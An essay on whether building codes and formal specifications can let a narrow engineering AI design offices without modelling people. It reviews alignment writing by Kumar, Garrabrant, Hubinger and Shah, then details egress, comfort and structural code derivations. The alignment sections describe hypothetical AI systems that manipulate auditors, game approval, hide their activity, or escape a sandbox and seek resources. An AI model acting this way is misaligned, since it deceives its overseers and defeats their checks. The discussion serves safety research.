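# Building codes and formal specifications as a substitute for modelling people in narrow engineering AI

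## What it means to settle human-facing requirements in advance

Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems that work only on science and engineering and hold as little information about people as possible. The products of such a system would still have to suit the people who use them. One answer, which can be called precompilation, is for people to settle the human-facing requirements beforehand and give the system only the resulting rules, so that it needs no model of people of its own. Building codes, the published technical requirements for buildings that architects and engineers have long worked to, could supply rules on matters such as escape from fire, structural strength and access for disabled people.

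Suppose a property developer asks a narrow AI to design an eight-storey office building for a city plot, within a budget. Much of the job is physics, such as calculating the loads on the columns and the heat lost through the glass. The rest depends on the people inside. They must be able to escape a fire, including those who use wheelchairs and those who turn back for their belongings. They must also be able to open the doors and work at a desk all day without getting too cold. Since no building is free of risk, somebody also has to decide what chance of a fatal fire or collapse is acceptable. A human architect uses much of this knowledge without noticing it, but the AI's designers have deliberately left it out.

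A building code could settle many human-facing requirements in advance. The *2025 Oregon Fire Code* (2025), from the International Code Council, whose model codes are widely used in the United States, requires ceilings along escape routes to be at least 7 feet 6 inches (2286 mm) high, with exceptions for cases such as sloped ceilings. A designer can apply that number without knowing how tall people are. Similarly, one American clause calculates the stair capacity a storey needs by multiplying the number of people the stairs serve on that storey by 0.3 inch (7.6 mm), which gives 60 inches for 200 people. The 0.3 already reflects whatever the drafters believed about crowds on stairs, so the designer only has to multiply.

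### Clauses, specifications and constraints

The clauses on ceiling height and the stair factor are prescriptive, meaning that they fix a measurable feature of the design. A performance-based clause states a result, such as safe escape, and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. The International Code Council's *2024 IBC Significant Changes* (2023), a set of training slides on the International Building Code (IBC), says that the 2024 edition accepts performance-based alternatives, except for structural materials or structural designs, if they comply with the Council's separate Performance Code.

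An AI without a model of people can check a ceiling height by geometry alone, but it can't show that frightened people will find their way out along an unusual route, because that requires predicting what they will do. A performance-based clause therefore leaves some of the work that settling requirements in advance was meant to finish, and a human engineer or other software has to do it.

A human model here means any representation a system uses to predict what people do, want, approve of or can withstand. An evacuation simulation counts, and so does a table of comfortable room temperatures if the system uses it to forecast complaints. Some cases are close. The stair factor came from somebody's predictions about people, but a system that only multiplies by it makes no such predictions, so it doesn't have a human model in this sense.

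A formal specification states a requirement in a mathematical language with exact meaning, so that a machine can test or prove whether a design meets it. Write R for the escape route and h(p) for the clear height in millimetres above a point p. The ceiling clause then becomes

h(p) ≥ 2286 for every p in R,

leaving aside its exceptions, which would need formulas of their own. This is a constraint, a condition that a design either meets or fails. An objective is a quantity to make as large or as small as possible, such as floor area or cost. Together they give the AI a standard problem in optimisation: among all designs x, find the one with the largest F(x) for which

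g₁(x) ≤ 0, g₂(x) ≤ 0, …, gₙ(x) ≤ 0.

The ceiling clause is one of the g's: 2286 minus the lowest clear height anywhere in R. The problem represents people only through the g's, and perhaps through F, if F includes the rent tenants will pay. The optimiser will give up anything else people care about for any gain in F, however small.

### The case for a system that does not model people

Precompilation is extra work, and a system that could predict what tenants like would avoid much of it. The fullest argument against relying on such predictions is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Because human values are hard to write down, much safety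 research had tried to have systems learn them from what people choose or approve. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on systems that don't model people.

The argument starts from the difference between what people would want on reflection and how they judge whether they have got it, such as by approving something after a quick look. A human model captures how they judge, so a system that optimises hard against that model can raise approval even as approval stops reflecting what people want. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

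Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with an AGI that is to design a mass-transit system for a new city. Its operators are not sure that they have solved the safety problems, so they first run it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The operators must now decide whether to run the system on the real city and build the result. If the system does not model people, a design that looks good is fairly strong evidence of a good design, because the system was better equipped to solve the transit problem than to make a design look good. If it does model people, its design will be fitted partly to the transit problem and partly to the people judging it. The operators cannot separate the two, because they have only their own judgement to go on.

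They want to protect the independence of the audit. They express this through mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In their account, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and its auditors' judgement. Bayes' rule, applied here to invented numbers, shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and the auditors pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Now suppose the system learns what auditors respond to, so that 60% of its bad designs pass. The probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, although the auditors are as careful as before.

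For the office building, this worry applies more to some items than to others. An engineer can recompute the load on a column, so a system can't use insight into engineers to get a weak column past the check. Whether an odd escape route will make sense to people in smoke is more a matter of impression, so the worry is real there. A mechanical check against a written clause is appealing largely because it resembles the recalculation. Human review brings back some of the trouble even when the system knows nothing about people, because operators who keep rejecting and debugging designs will drift towards versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this but think the pressure is weaker than it is inside a system that models its judges.

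Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is about mistakes programmers make when implementing a correct theory of a safe system. They expect the resulting misbehaviour to be worse if it draws on knowledge of what people want than if it has nothing to do with people. For example, if a flipped sign makes a system pursue the reverse of its goal, a system meant to raise a puzzle score would do something pointless, but one meant to pursue what people value could do the worst things possible. In the office, a flipped sign on the ceiling clause would produce ceilings that are visibly too low, whereas one on an accurate model of comfort would produce a building as unpleasant as the system can make it, perhaps in ways that take the tenants a year to identify.

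A bug could also lead a system to use a good psychological model for manipulation, since the model would help it find loopholes that people overlook and hide its activity from them. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that, in the space of possible designs, systems that model people are very close to systems that manipulate them. If a system accurately encodes human values and cares about them, outsiders can also threaten those values to extort something from it. More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts agents may develop agents inside itself, though Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people adds only a little to that last risk. They do not present any of these concerns as decisive.

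An earlier form of the idea appears in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and a behaviorist genie cannot model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Its appeal is that it could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. The restriction would be hard to enforce, because one of the entry's requirements is a reliable way for the system or its supervisors to notice every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something else that humans partly affect. An occupied office is one example, since even the heat its occupants give off affects it.

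A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness for safety. The commenter adds that if control of an AI fails once the AI starts thinking about people, something was already deeply wrong with it. Both objections apply more to an AGI than to a design tool. A program that lays out floors and sizes beams loses less usefulness by not understanding minds.

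### Turning useful tasks into human-independent ones

To find work for systems that don't model people, Kumar and Garrabrant call for turning useful tasks into well-specified, human-independent ones. They would allow only humans, or systems that do not model humans, to do this. Otherwise, the human modelling would only move to the system that writes the specification. A building code written by committees of engineers meets this restriction, but one drafted by a large language model from a million complaints about offices would not. Their post does not discuss building codes, but it lists AI systems with clear formal specifications among the existing work that avoids human models.

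They acknowledge that explicit specifications are fragile, because people usually leave out something they care about, and that it is hard to see how to automate the step from a vague wish to a correct specification without modelling the person who has the wish. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks. Even a complete solution to a well-specified problem, such as theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, does not obviously lead to a better future, since somebody still has to use it well. They conclude that developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because they should either do it very well or not at all, depending on whether it is a good idea. By that standard, an office AI that combines a thorough building code with a crude model of occupants' comfort would be an uneasy compromise.

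*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training plan of this kind called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems from science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools to inspect what the neural network computes and make sure that it is not modelling anything outside its sandbox. The expected benefit is a system that is powerful at technical problems and much less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behaviour.

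Hubinger doubts nearly every part of this approach. He thinks people probably wouldn't like a model that pursued its training objective perfectly, because in the limit the best solvers of technical problems would have instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans. The sandbox might prevent that in practice, but a model that considers only the sandbox could still create other models that consider what lies outside it. He suggests that developers could either try to prevent any goal-directed optimisation from arising inside the model, or make sure that any that does arise is myopic, meaning that it follows a fixed standard and ignores the consequences of its outputs. He hopes that either condition would be easier to enforce if the model doesn't model humans.

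He is divided on how useful STEM AI would be. Confining an advanced AI to technical problems could massively limit its uses, but progress on protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger benefits than any other kind of AI would. The drawback he stresses most is that STEM AI, alone among his eleven proposals, cannot help with alignment research, because its safety depends on its not thinking about humans. The world could end up with technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer.

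Protein folding, one of his examples of a suitable problem, does not depend on what anyone wants, but most engineering does, including the office. Without some way to put human requirements into technical form, STEM AI would be limited to a rather small set of problems. Codes are the obvious candidate for doing this.

### Oversight and the cost of ignorance

Garrabrant returned to the subject in a February 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and by then his main reason had changed. He was now mainly concerned with what an inspector could distinguish inside a system. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of effort, people might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of telling legitimate thought about humans from manipulation. An inspector would therefore have some chance of detecting violations only if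 the ban covered all thought about humans.

Shah, too, would rather see AI used in physics and engineering than in sales and marketing. But he thought that human modelling is a matter of degree, and that the task mostly determines the degree.

The main counterargument concerns oversight. Developers can give a system feedback on its results, and in physics or engineering this feedback can be nearly independent of people. They can also give feedback on how the system reached its answer, but both men agreed that this carries far more information about humans. Shah guessed ten times more for a physics system, though he said he had made the number up. A developer who wants the system to stay ignorant of people has to forgo much of this feedback on reasoning. The system must then develop its own ways of reasoning through something like evolution, and these may be alien and hard to follow.

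Garrabrant thought that a system that knows about people might manipulate them, and that a system nobody supervised might reason in strange ways. He saw these as different kinds of risk, was unsure which was worse, and wanted work on both. Shah thought close oversight was much more likely to succeed. He was also more worried about STEM AI the further its abilities went beyond the human level, because a system with goals might seek resources, start studying the outside world, and discover people.

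The code check in the office example is almost purely feedback on results. Software measures the corridor and returns a pass or a fail, and nobody comments on how the AI came to draw it. This gives the AI little information about people, but it leaves its reasoning entirely unsupervised. For a tool that arranges floors and ducts, that trade-off looks acceptable to me only in the sense that engineers already make it with ordinary optimisation software. Shah's objection seems hard to answer for a system much more capable than its inspectors.

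Shah had also replied to the 2019 post with an argument about information. People want only a tiny fraction of the behaviours an AI could have, and each bit of information about their wishes halves the range that remains, so twenty bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. On this view, the most useful systems take in the most bits and interpret them correctly, and a system that has done so understands people well. He allowed one possible exception, tools that work from formal specifications, but expected their usefulness to reach an upper limit. A building code supplies many of these bits at once, already interpreted. The limit depends on how many of the bits an office needs are in the code.

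Other proposals let the AI know about people but remove something else, such as its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a research plan for Scientist AI, a system that has no goals of its own and outputs only its best estimates of conditional probabilities. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that this should remove the incentive to manipulate because training does not reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions after deployment. Such a system can learn from human documents labelled by source and context, so that it treats a claim in a document as evidence that somebody made the claim. An office AI of this kind could read every complaint that tenants have ever written. If training does prevent goals from emerging, much of the safety case for precompilation disappears, but while that is in doubt, keeping the AI ignorant of people still has some value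 as a second barrier.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a safe system needs knowledge of people. He wants to enclose neural networks in a guardrail that can veto harmful outputs, and the guardrail needs a world model, a description of how the environment behaves. Since the unforeseen consequences of AI affect social life as much as physical things, he concludes that the model must include the human social world. His own account of engineering suggests a partial reply. A steam locomotive runs on rails, so its safety case need not cover streets, fields and beaches. A code might similarly narrow the office AI's problem, provided that the drafters have already dealt with the social consequences, though Worden would presumably doubt that they have.

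### Coverage and ignorance

Precompilation rests on two claims. The coverage claim is that the rules capture the judgements about people that matter for the design in hand. The ignorance claim is that a system working from the rules does not acquire a usable model of people. Either claim can fail while the other holds, though a good code seems to satisfy both. An AI that knows nothing about people could follow every clause and still design an office that nobody can bear to work in. A code thorough enough to deal with glare, noise, privacy and panic might produce excellent offices, but it might also contain enough information about people to give the system a usable model of them.

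The two failures also have different consequences. If coverage fails, the result is a bad building, which people can often notice and repair, though not always before someone is hurt. If ignorance fails, the building may be fine, but there is no longer a reason to use such a restricted system. The two claims are also in tension, because each clause added for coverage is more evidence about people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even seemingly independent tasks reveal a little about the human motives behind them.

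Several steps separate the people who will work in the office from the finished design. Researchers and committees collect facts about people, such as how they move, what they can reach and what risks they accept. Drafters turn the facts into written clauses, and programmers translate the clauses into rules that a machine can check. The AI searches the designs that pass for the one that scores best on the objective. Someone may then prove mathematically that the design satisfies the rules, but the proof holds only relative to those rules and a stated world model. Where the wording does not settle a case, someone has to rule on it. The International Code Council's *2024 IBC Code and Commentary* (2024) gives the code official sole authority and responsibility for interpreting the IBC; the Council's own commentary is advisory.

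## How a code turns facts about people into numbers

When a committee sets a number in a code, it combines facts about people, such as how fast a crowd comes down a stair, with decisions made on their behalf, such as how long the crowd may take. The finished clause usually includes neither the facts nor the decisions. In the office building, stair width, room temperature and frame strength all depend on such numbers, which committees arrived at in quite different ways.

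### Stair width

Suppose the fullest floor of the office holds 300 people. The IBC's stair clause, section 1005.3.1, requires 0.3 inch (7.6 mm) of stair width per person, so the floor needs 300 × 7.6 = 2,280 mm, or two stairs of 1,140 mm each. *Are You Measuring Stair Egress Widths Correctly?* (2019), a guide by the vendor Upside Innovations that quotes the clause, mentions an exception for buildings with sprinklers and an emergency voice alarm, so an office with both might need less.

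The 300 also comes from a rule. *Egress & Stairs* (King, 2013), a set of lecture slides for college students, starts from the floor area each occupant takes up and multiplies by the width factor several steps later. In King's example, 500 people need 150 inches of stair but only 100 inches of door, because the factor for doors is smaller, at 0.2 inch.

A very simple model of a crowd shows what such a factor contains. Let F be the number of people who come down each metre of stair width per second, and T the time that the committee allows. A stair of width w then lets F × w × T people through. If N people need it, the width per person is

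w/N = 1/(F × T).

The factor of 7.6 mm per person combines a fact about people, the flow rate F, with a decision, the time T allowed to clear the floor. Their product, F × T, is about 132 people per metre of stair width, and any pair of values with that product gives the same clause. For example, if one person per second comes down each metre of width, the factor allows 132 seconds to clear the floor. If the tenants were older and came down at 0.6 of that rate, they would take about 220 seconds on the same stairs. The design would still pass, because the clause includes neither age nor time.

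The rules around the factor contain further decisions. The IBC counts each storey's occupants separately, so stairs sized for 300 people also serve every other floor. If all seven upper floors held 300 people and emptied at once, 2,100 people would need about 15 minutes at the same rate. The rule therefore relies on the floors leaving in turn, or on the stair enclosure keeping out fire and smoke while people queue in it. According to King's slides, at least half the capacity must also remain if one exit is lost. With two equal stairs, the rule therefore allows 300 people to be left with 1,140 mm, which doubles the time.

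It is harder to say whose movement the 0.3 describes. *Fire Protection History-Part 236* (Schulte, 2014) reprints part of a 1915 report by a committee of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American body that writes fire standards. The committee gives a minimum rate of 30 inches of stair width per 100 people, which is the same 0.3 inch per person. The passage contains no measurements of crowds. The committee wanted the width of new stairs to increase in increments of 22 inches because it was "pretty well convinced" that the average person needs that much space, and it said no one would plan to run women employees rapidly down ten or fifteen storeys. Schulte notes that today's factor matches the 1915 rate, though this doesn't prove that one came from the other. A reader of the modern clause can't tell whether the factor is a measured flow or an old rule of thumb.

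The 1915 committee also qualified its number, which the modern clause does not do. It warned that 30 inches was "simply a rate" and that no building need be accepted with so little. It discussed a chart from the Wisconsin code in which the required stair width rose with building height, up to 75 inches per 100 people on each floor for the best buildings of seven storeys or more. Under that chart, the eight-storey office would need 225 inches for a floor of 300 people, compared with 90 inches today.

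The difference arose because the committee thought people in a tall building would take refuge in the stair enclosure and practically stand still. Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 251* describes another old rule with the same assumption, which works out at about 1.05 inches per person, three and a half times the modern factor. The modern factor is smaller because it is based on people walking out rather than waiting inside the enclosure.

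Later counts also contradicted the rule in an NFPA code that a 44-inch stair carries two files of people and that another 4 inches adds no capacity because it doesn't make room for a third. According to *Minimum Stair Width for Evacuation, Overtaking Movement and Counterflow*, the code cited no specific study for this. Work by the stair researcher Jake Pauls and others showed that flow rises in proportion to effective width, which is the stair's width minus the space people leave at the sides. On a 44-inch stair, an extra 4 inches raises flow by about 13%, and an extra 12 inches by about 38%.

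Even a well-measured flow leaves out much of what people do in a fire. The formula above has no separate term for an occupant who turns back for a laptop, and can reflect the delay only as a slightly lower F. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, describes a practice of sizing stairs for the fullest floor with little or no consideration of occupant behaviour, and it lists changing occupant demographics among the pressures on that practice. Walter's *NIST Conducts Stairwell Evacuation Study* reports that NIST's researchers measured speeds on stairs close to those in earlier studies. The researchers concluded that psychological and behavioural factors may matter more to how fast people get out, and that simplified assumptions about behaviour could lead to unsafe designs.

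### Room temperature

For comfort, the committees adopted an explicit model of people. In the 1960s the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger developed the predicted mean vote (PMV), the average answer that a large group would give if asked how warm they feel on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The formula has six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, the radiant temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity. The other two describe the people in it, by their clothing and by their metabolic rate, the heat a body produces at a given activity. A companion formula converts the vote into a predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

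PPD = 100 − 95 exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²).

This gives 5% at a PMV of 0, about 10% at ±0.5 and about 26% at ±1. By this formula, one person in twenty is unhappy even in the best possible room, so a committee has to decide how many unhappy people to accept. Standard 55 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, normally defines acceptable conditions as a PMV between −0.5 and +0.5. Designers may see only the resulting temperatures. Bjarne Olesen of the Technical University of Denmark reproduces a table from existing standards in which one category of office should be at 20 to 24 °C in winter and 23 to 26 °C in summer, when people wear lighter clothes.

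Researchers can test the formula on a large scale because it is public and people can report how warm they feel. Fanger's evidence came from 1,396 people, mainly college-aged students, in climate chambers. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, used a database of about 107,000 records from more than 50 field studies in real buildings. For 56,771 of the records, they could compare the person's own vote with the PMV for the same conditions. The two agreed 34% of the time, and the average error was about one unit on the scale. The formula was most accurate when it predicted neutral, at 43%. When it predicted cold, it was right 7% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the seven answers at random.

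By their count, 23,035 of the 56,771 votes were neutral, so always predicting "neutral" would have been right about 41% of the time, more often than the formula was.

PMV is meant to predict a group's average vote, and no single number could match every vote because people in the same room differ. However, Cheung and colleagues also compared the predictions with average votes, and the error was still about one unit. People in real buildings felt much less hot or cold than the formula predicted. When it predicted "cold", they felt slightly cool on average, and when it predicted "hot", they felt slightly warm. This is most likely because people adapt. They change their clothes, open windows and get used to a climate, and Fanger's subjects in the chambers could do little of this.

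The predictions of dissatisfaction were no more accurate. Where PMV predicted a neutral room, PPD implies that 5% of occupants will be dissatisfied, but occupants rated such conditions unacceptable in about 25% of votes. Where PMV predicted a cool or cold room, they rated the conditions acceptable in about three quarters of votes. The comparison is imperfect because acceptability is not quite the same as satisfaction. ASHRAE had already removed PPD from the 2017 edition of Standard 55 because earlier field studies had found only a weak relation between it and the dissatisfaction people reported.

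*Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*, which used 41,977 records from a Chinese database, reports somewhat better accuracy for air-conditioned buildings, at 41.2%, and 31.9% for buildings running without heating or cooling. Accuracy did not exceed 60% in any subset. For the office AI, this means that a room can satisfy the comfort clause while a sizeable minority of the people in it would call it unacceptable.

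The metabolic rate has caused a separate dispute. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015), in *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, argued that its standard values describe an average man and may overestimate women's rates by up to 35%. They based this on measurements of 16 young women doing office work. National Geographic describes the standard man as 40 years old and 70 kg. If a formula overestimates women's body heat, rooms set by it will be too cold for them.

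Olesen rejected this. Building Design+Construction's *Difference in male-female thermal comfort is due to clothing, ASHRAE says* identifies him as a former chair of the Standard 55 committee, so he was not neutral, but he had data from the laboratory studies behind the standards. These studies tested equal numbers of men and women in the same clothing, doing the same activity. In the largest comparison, 488 men preferred 25.4 °C on average and 488 women preferred 25.8 °C. Women's lower metabolism made little difference to the preferred temperature, because their skin was slightly cooler and they lost less heat through evaporation. Olesen attributed most of the difference in real offices to clothing, and pointed out that Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt had measured no men for comparison.

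Much of the disagreement is about what the metabolic number means. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt treat it as a physical quantity, which can be wrong for half the population, while Olesen treats it as a label for the kind of activity. For him, a wrong value does no harm as long as the formula was fitted to the votes of men and women who shared the same label. That seems a good defence of the average recommended temperature, but it doesn't show that men and women are equally comfortable when a room is warmer or cooler than that. Olesen cites a meta-analysis in which women were more likely than men to express dissatisfaction, with a ratio of 1.74, and were more sensitive to rooms cooler than the optimum.

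Offices often depart from the temperatures that comfort standards recommend. In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 American office buildings. They found that 38% of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, against the 20% limit in comfort standards, and that nearly two thirds of the dissatisfied were women. They attribute much of the gap to overcooling, in which operators run the air conditioning below the recommended temperatures. Their sample may not represent American offices, since 45% of the surveys came from California. According to the researchers, raising summer thermostats to the recommended range would help, so part of the problem is that people ignore the code. An AI that designs a building has no influence over the people who later set its thermostats.

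### Structural strength

Structural safety calculations account for people partly as weight, since the load on a floor includes its occupants and their furniture. The calculations also depend on someone's decision about how often a structure may fail and kill people.

Let R be the strength of a column and S the load on it. Both are uncertain, so engineers describe each by an average, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely it varies. The reliability index is

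β = (μR − μS)/√(σR² + σS²).

The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the average safety margin, which is strength minus load, and zero, where the column fails. Suppose strength and load are independent and normally distributed, with averages of 180 and 100 tonnes and standard deviations of 15 tonnes each. The margin then has an average of 80 tonnes and a standard deviation of about 21.2 tonnes, so β is 80/21.2, or about 3.8. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), or about 8 in 100,000, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

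A slightly stronger column would be much safer. Raising the average strength from 180 to 190 tonnes lifts β to about 4.2 and cuts the probability of failure to about 1 in 100,000. Raising the strength further would cut it again. Statistics can't determine how low the probability should be, so a committee has to choose a target.

EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, recommends minimum values of β that depend on the consequences of failure. Its annex gives an office building as an example of a structure whose failure would have medium consequences. The probabilities below are calculated from β using the normal distribution.

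| Consequences of failure | Examples | Minimum β over 50 years | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | About 9 in 1,000,000 |
| Medium | Offices, housing | 3.8 | About 7 in 100,000 |
| Low | Farm buildings that people do not normally enter | 3.3 | About 5 in 10,000 |

*Target Reliability*, a chapter of a model code by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), explains unusually openly how such targets can arise. The committee treats choosing a target as an optimisation problem, because more material costs money but reduces the expected loss from failure. When that loss includes lives, the calculation needs a monetary value for human life, which the committee admits is controversial. Analysts often avoid setting this value by calculating the cost per life saved and comparing it with spending per life saved in other systems.

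Suppose that failure of the column above would kill ten people and that the extra 10 tonnes of strength costs €1,400 (both figures are invented). The stronger column lowers the probability of failure by 7 in 100,000, so it saves 0.0007 lives on average, at €2 million per life. A committee that requires it has in effect decided that saving a life is worth at least €2 million, while one that accepts the weaker column has decided that it is worth less, even if no member put it that way.

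Experts disagree about how reliable a building should be. For an office building where safety measures have a normal cost, JCSS proposes a β of 4.2 for a single year, or about 1 failure in 100,000. EN 1990's figure for one year is 4.7, or about 1 in a million. Where safety measures are expensive, JCSS accepts more failures in the same kind of building and lowers its target to 3.3, or about 5 failures in 10,000 each year, even though a failure would be just as deadly.

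Designers rarely see any of this. EN 1990 recommends that they multiply permanent loads, such as the weight of the concrete, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as people and furniture, by 1.5 when those loads make failure more likely. They also use separate safety factors for the materials. According to EN 1990, a design that follows the recommended factors generally has a β above 3.8 over 50 years. An AI that designs offices could apply these factors perfectly without any information about how the committee valued a life.

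In some cases nobody may have made that valuation explicitly. EN 1990 allows drafters to set the factors by calibrating them to long experience of building tradition. The factors then reflect the risks that earlier builders and occupants lived with, which is some evidence of what people will tolerate, though few of them can have known how large those risks were.

National choices widen the range further. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, calculated β for structural members designed to the Eurocodes, the European structural standards headed by EN 1990, with each country's own parameters. The results ranged from 2.9, for a composite floor slab in Latvia, to 6.8, for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. At face value, these results mean that the slab has about 2 chances in 1,000 of failing and the wall less than 1 in a billion. A whole structure is normally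 more reliable than a single member. Many real buildings also have spare strength, which becomes important once an optimiser starts to remove it.

JCSS states that its target probabilities apply to structures as designed and exclude failures from human error or ignorance, so they don't forecast how many buildings will fall down. Separate rules for checking and inspection are supposed to catch gross errors. Using the target therefore means assuming that other people do their jobs, which is another judgement about people, and it isn't visible in the partial factors.

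EN 1990 is less definite about a much milder problem, floors that vibrate when people walk on them. Under the code, the designer should keep the floor's natural frequency above an appropriate value agreed with the client or the relevant authority. So the AI can get a number for the acceptable risk of a fatal column failure, but it may have to ask what minimum frequency to use for a floor.

### Frozen human models

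In each of these cases, people modelled other people, stopped at some date and wrote down the result. In this sense a code contains frozen human models, though how much of the original model survives varies. The stair factor records only an answer and the partial factors record the outcome of a value judgement, while the PMV formula still predicts how people will vote.

The office AI can check a room against the range 23 to 26 °C without a human model, but it uses one if it searches for rooms with a good PMV. A developer who wants the AI to contain as little information about people as possible should prefer the range. But a fixed range doesn't adjust when the tenants wear heavier clothes or do more active work.

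One advantage of frozen models over a model that an AI learns for itself is that they are public, so outsiders can test and argue about them. Cheung and colleagues could show how badly PMV performs because they had the exact formula, and Olesen could answer the criticism about the standard man by pointing to the original subjects. The Joint Research Centre's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) explains how the partial factors relate to the underlying probabilities. Such arguments would be much harder to have about a preference learned by a neural network.

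Committees also leave a record of who wanted what. The International Code Council's *2007 Final Action Agenda* (2007) includes a proposal to revise the egress-width clause, and names the consultant who submitted it and the company he represented, Boeing. This record lets critics see whose interests were involved, though it doesn't make the process impartial, since a large company can afford a consultant and a future office worker usually can't. And because the committee finishes before the AI starts, the AI can't influence the standard used to judge its work, which is close to the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want to protect.

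An average also hides the people who differ from it, such as those who found a supposedly neutral room unacceptable in a quarter of votes. The models also become outdated, and revising them can be slow. According to NIST, escape systems have historically evolved in response to specific disasters with large losses, so some corrections came only after people had died. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of the right target for structures as ongoing for the second generation of the Eurocodes. An AI that receives the current factors as fixed constraints can't tell from them that the target is still under discussion.

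Experience corrects a code's fixed model least often in the parts with the highest stakes. PMV looks bad partly because thousands of people have told researchers how warm they felt. A stair factor is really tested only in a fire, and no one could confirm a failure probability of 7 in 100,000 over 50 years by watching a few office buildings. PMV's apparent weakness therefore doesn't show that the rest of the code is sound.

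Human designers can make up for some of this. An architect who learns that many of the office's staff are over sixty, or walk with difficulty, can make the stairs wider than the code requires. The narrow AI will provide the required 2,280 mm, and no more than that if its objective is to save floor area.

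## Translating written codes into rules a machine can check

Building codes are written for people, so someone has to turn each clause into a rule about the office AI's own description of the building before the AI can use it. This translation is part of what engineers call automated compliance checking. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, divide that process into four stages: interpreting the rules, preparing a model of the building, running the rules on that model and reporting the results. They regard interpretation as the main difficulty.

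### From a stair clause to a formula

The checking software works on a building information model (BIM), a digital description of a building's parts with their shapes and properties. Many design programs can save a BIM in an open format called IFC, which has separate entries for things such as the building, its spaces and its doors. To translate the IBC's stair clause, an engineer picks out the objects it concerns (the storeys, their rooms and the stairs that serve them), lists the properties that matter (stair width, room area and room use), and looks for conditions and exceptions.

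For a storey s, let W(s) be the total width in millimetres of the stairs that serve it, and N(s) the number of people on it. The clause becomes

W(s) ≥ k × N(s) for every storey s,

where k is normally 7.6. The clause doesn't supply N(s), so the engineer has to fetch it from another part of the code:

N(s) = A₁/a₁ + A₂/a₂ + …,

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the rooms, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the floor areas that the code assigns to each person for the rooms' uses.

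The exception lowers k in a building with sprinklers and an emergency voice alarm. Defeasible logic can express this, because in it the conclusion of a rule holds only until a stronger rule defeats it:

R₁: s is a storey ⇒ k = 7.6

R₂: the building has sprinklers and a voice alarm ⇒ k = the lower factor

R₂ > R₁

The last line makes R₂ the stronger rule. Without it, a building with both systems would have two different factors, and no conclusion about k would follow.

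Suppose the fullest floor has 2,400 m² of open office and 120 m² of meeting rooms, and the code assigns 10 m² to each person in an office and 2 m² to each person in a meeting room (all four figures are invented). The floor then holds 240 + 60 = 300 people and, without the exception, needs a total stair width of 2,280 mm. The software adds up the widths of the stairs in the model and returns a pass if the total is at least 2,280 mm and a fail if it is less.

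The result depends on the labels in the building model. If someone has labelled the meeting rooms as offices, the software counts 12 people in them instead of 60, and it will pass a floor whose stairs are 365 mm too narrow. A label such as "meeting room" is a prediction about how people will use the space, so the check still depends on a judgement about people, even though the clause is pure arithmetic.

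*Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of chain for exit doors. To check one door, software has to find the building's use in one entry and the room areas in others, then calculate the number of occupants. Many older checkers can only compare a door's width with a constant, so a person has to calculate the number of occupants beforehand and type it in, which is slow and error-prone.

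Software can misapply even a correct formula. Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design*, tried a commercial program, Solibri Model Checker, on the design of a health centre planned for the English West Midlands. The program correctly found that one treatment room and three consulting rooms were too small, but when it checked corridor widths, it wrongly reported problems at the doors. It may have treated the doors as obstacles or failed to process the corridors' irregular shapes. The researchers couldn't confirm the cause because the program doesn't show how it reaches its results, and they warn that similar errors could also let a faulty design pass.

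*Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out a smaller problem in Standard 90.1, ASHRAE's energy standard for buildings. The edition in American units has a limit of 25,000 square feet, which is about 2,323 m², but the metric edition rounds it to 2,300 m². A building of 2,310 m² is therefore below the American limit and above the metric one. Software that simply converts the units applies a limit that the metric edition doesn't contain.

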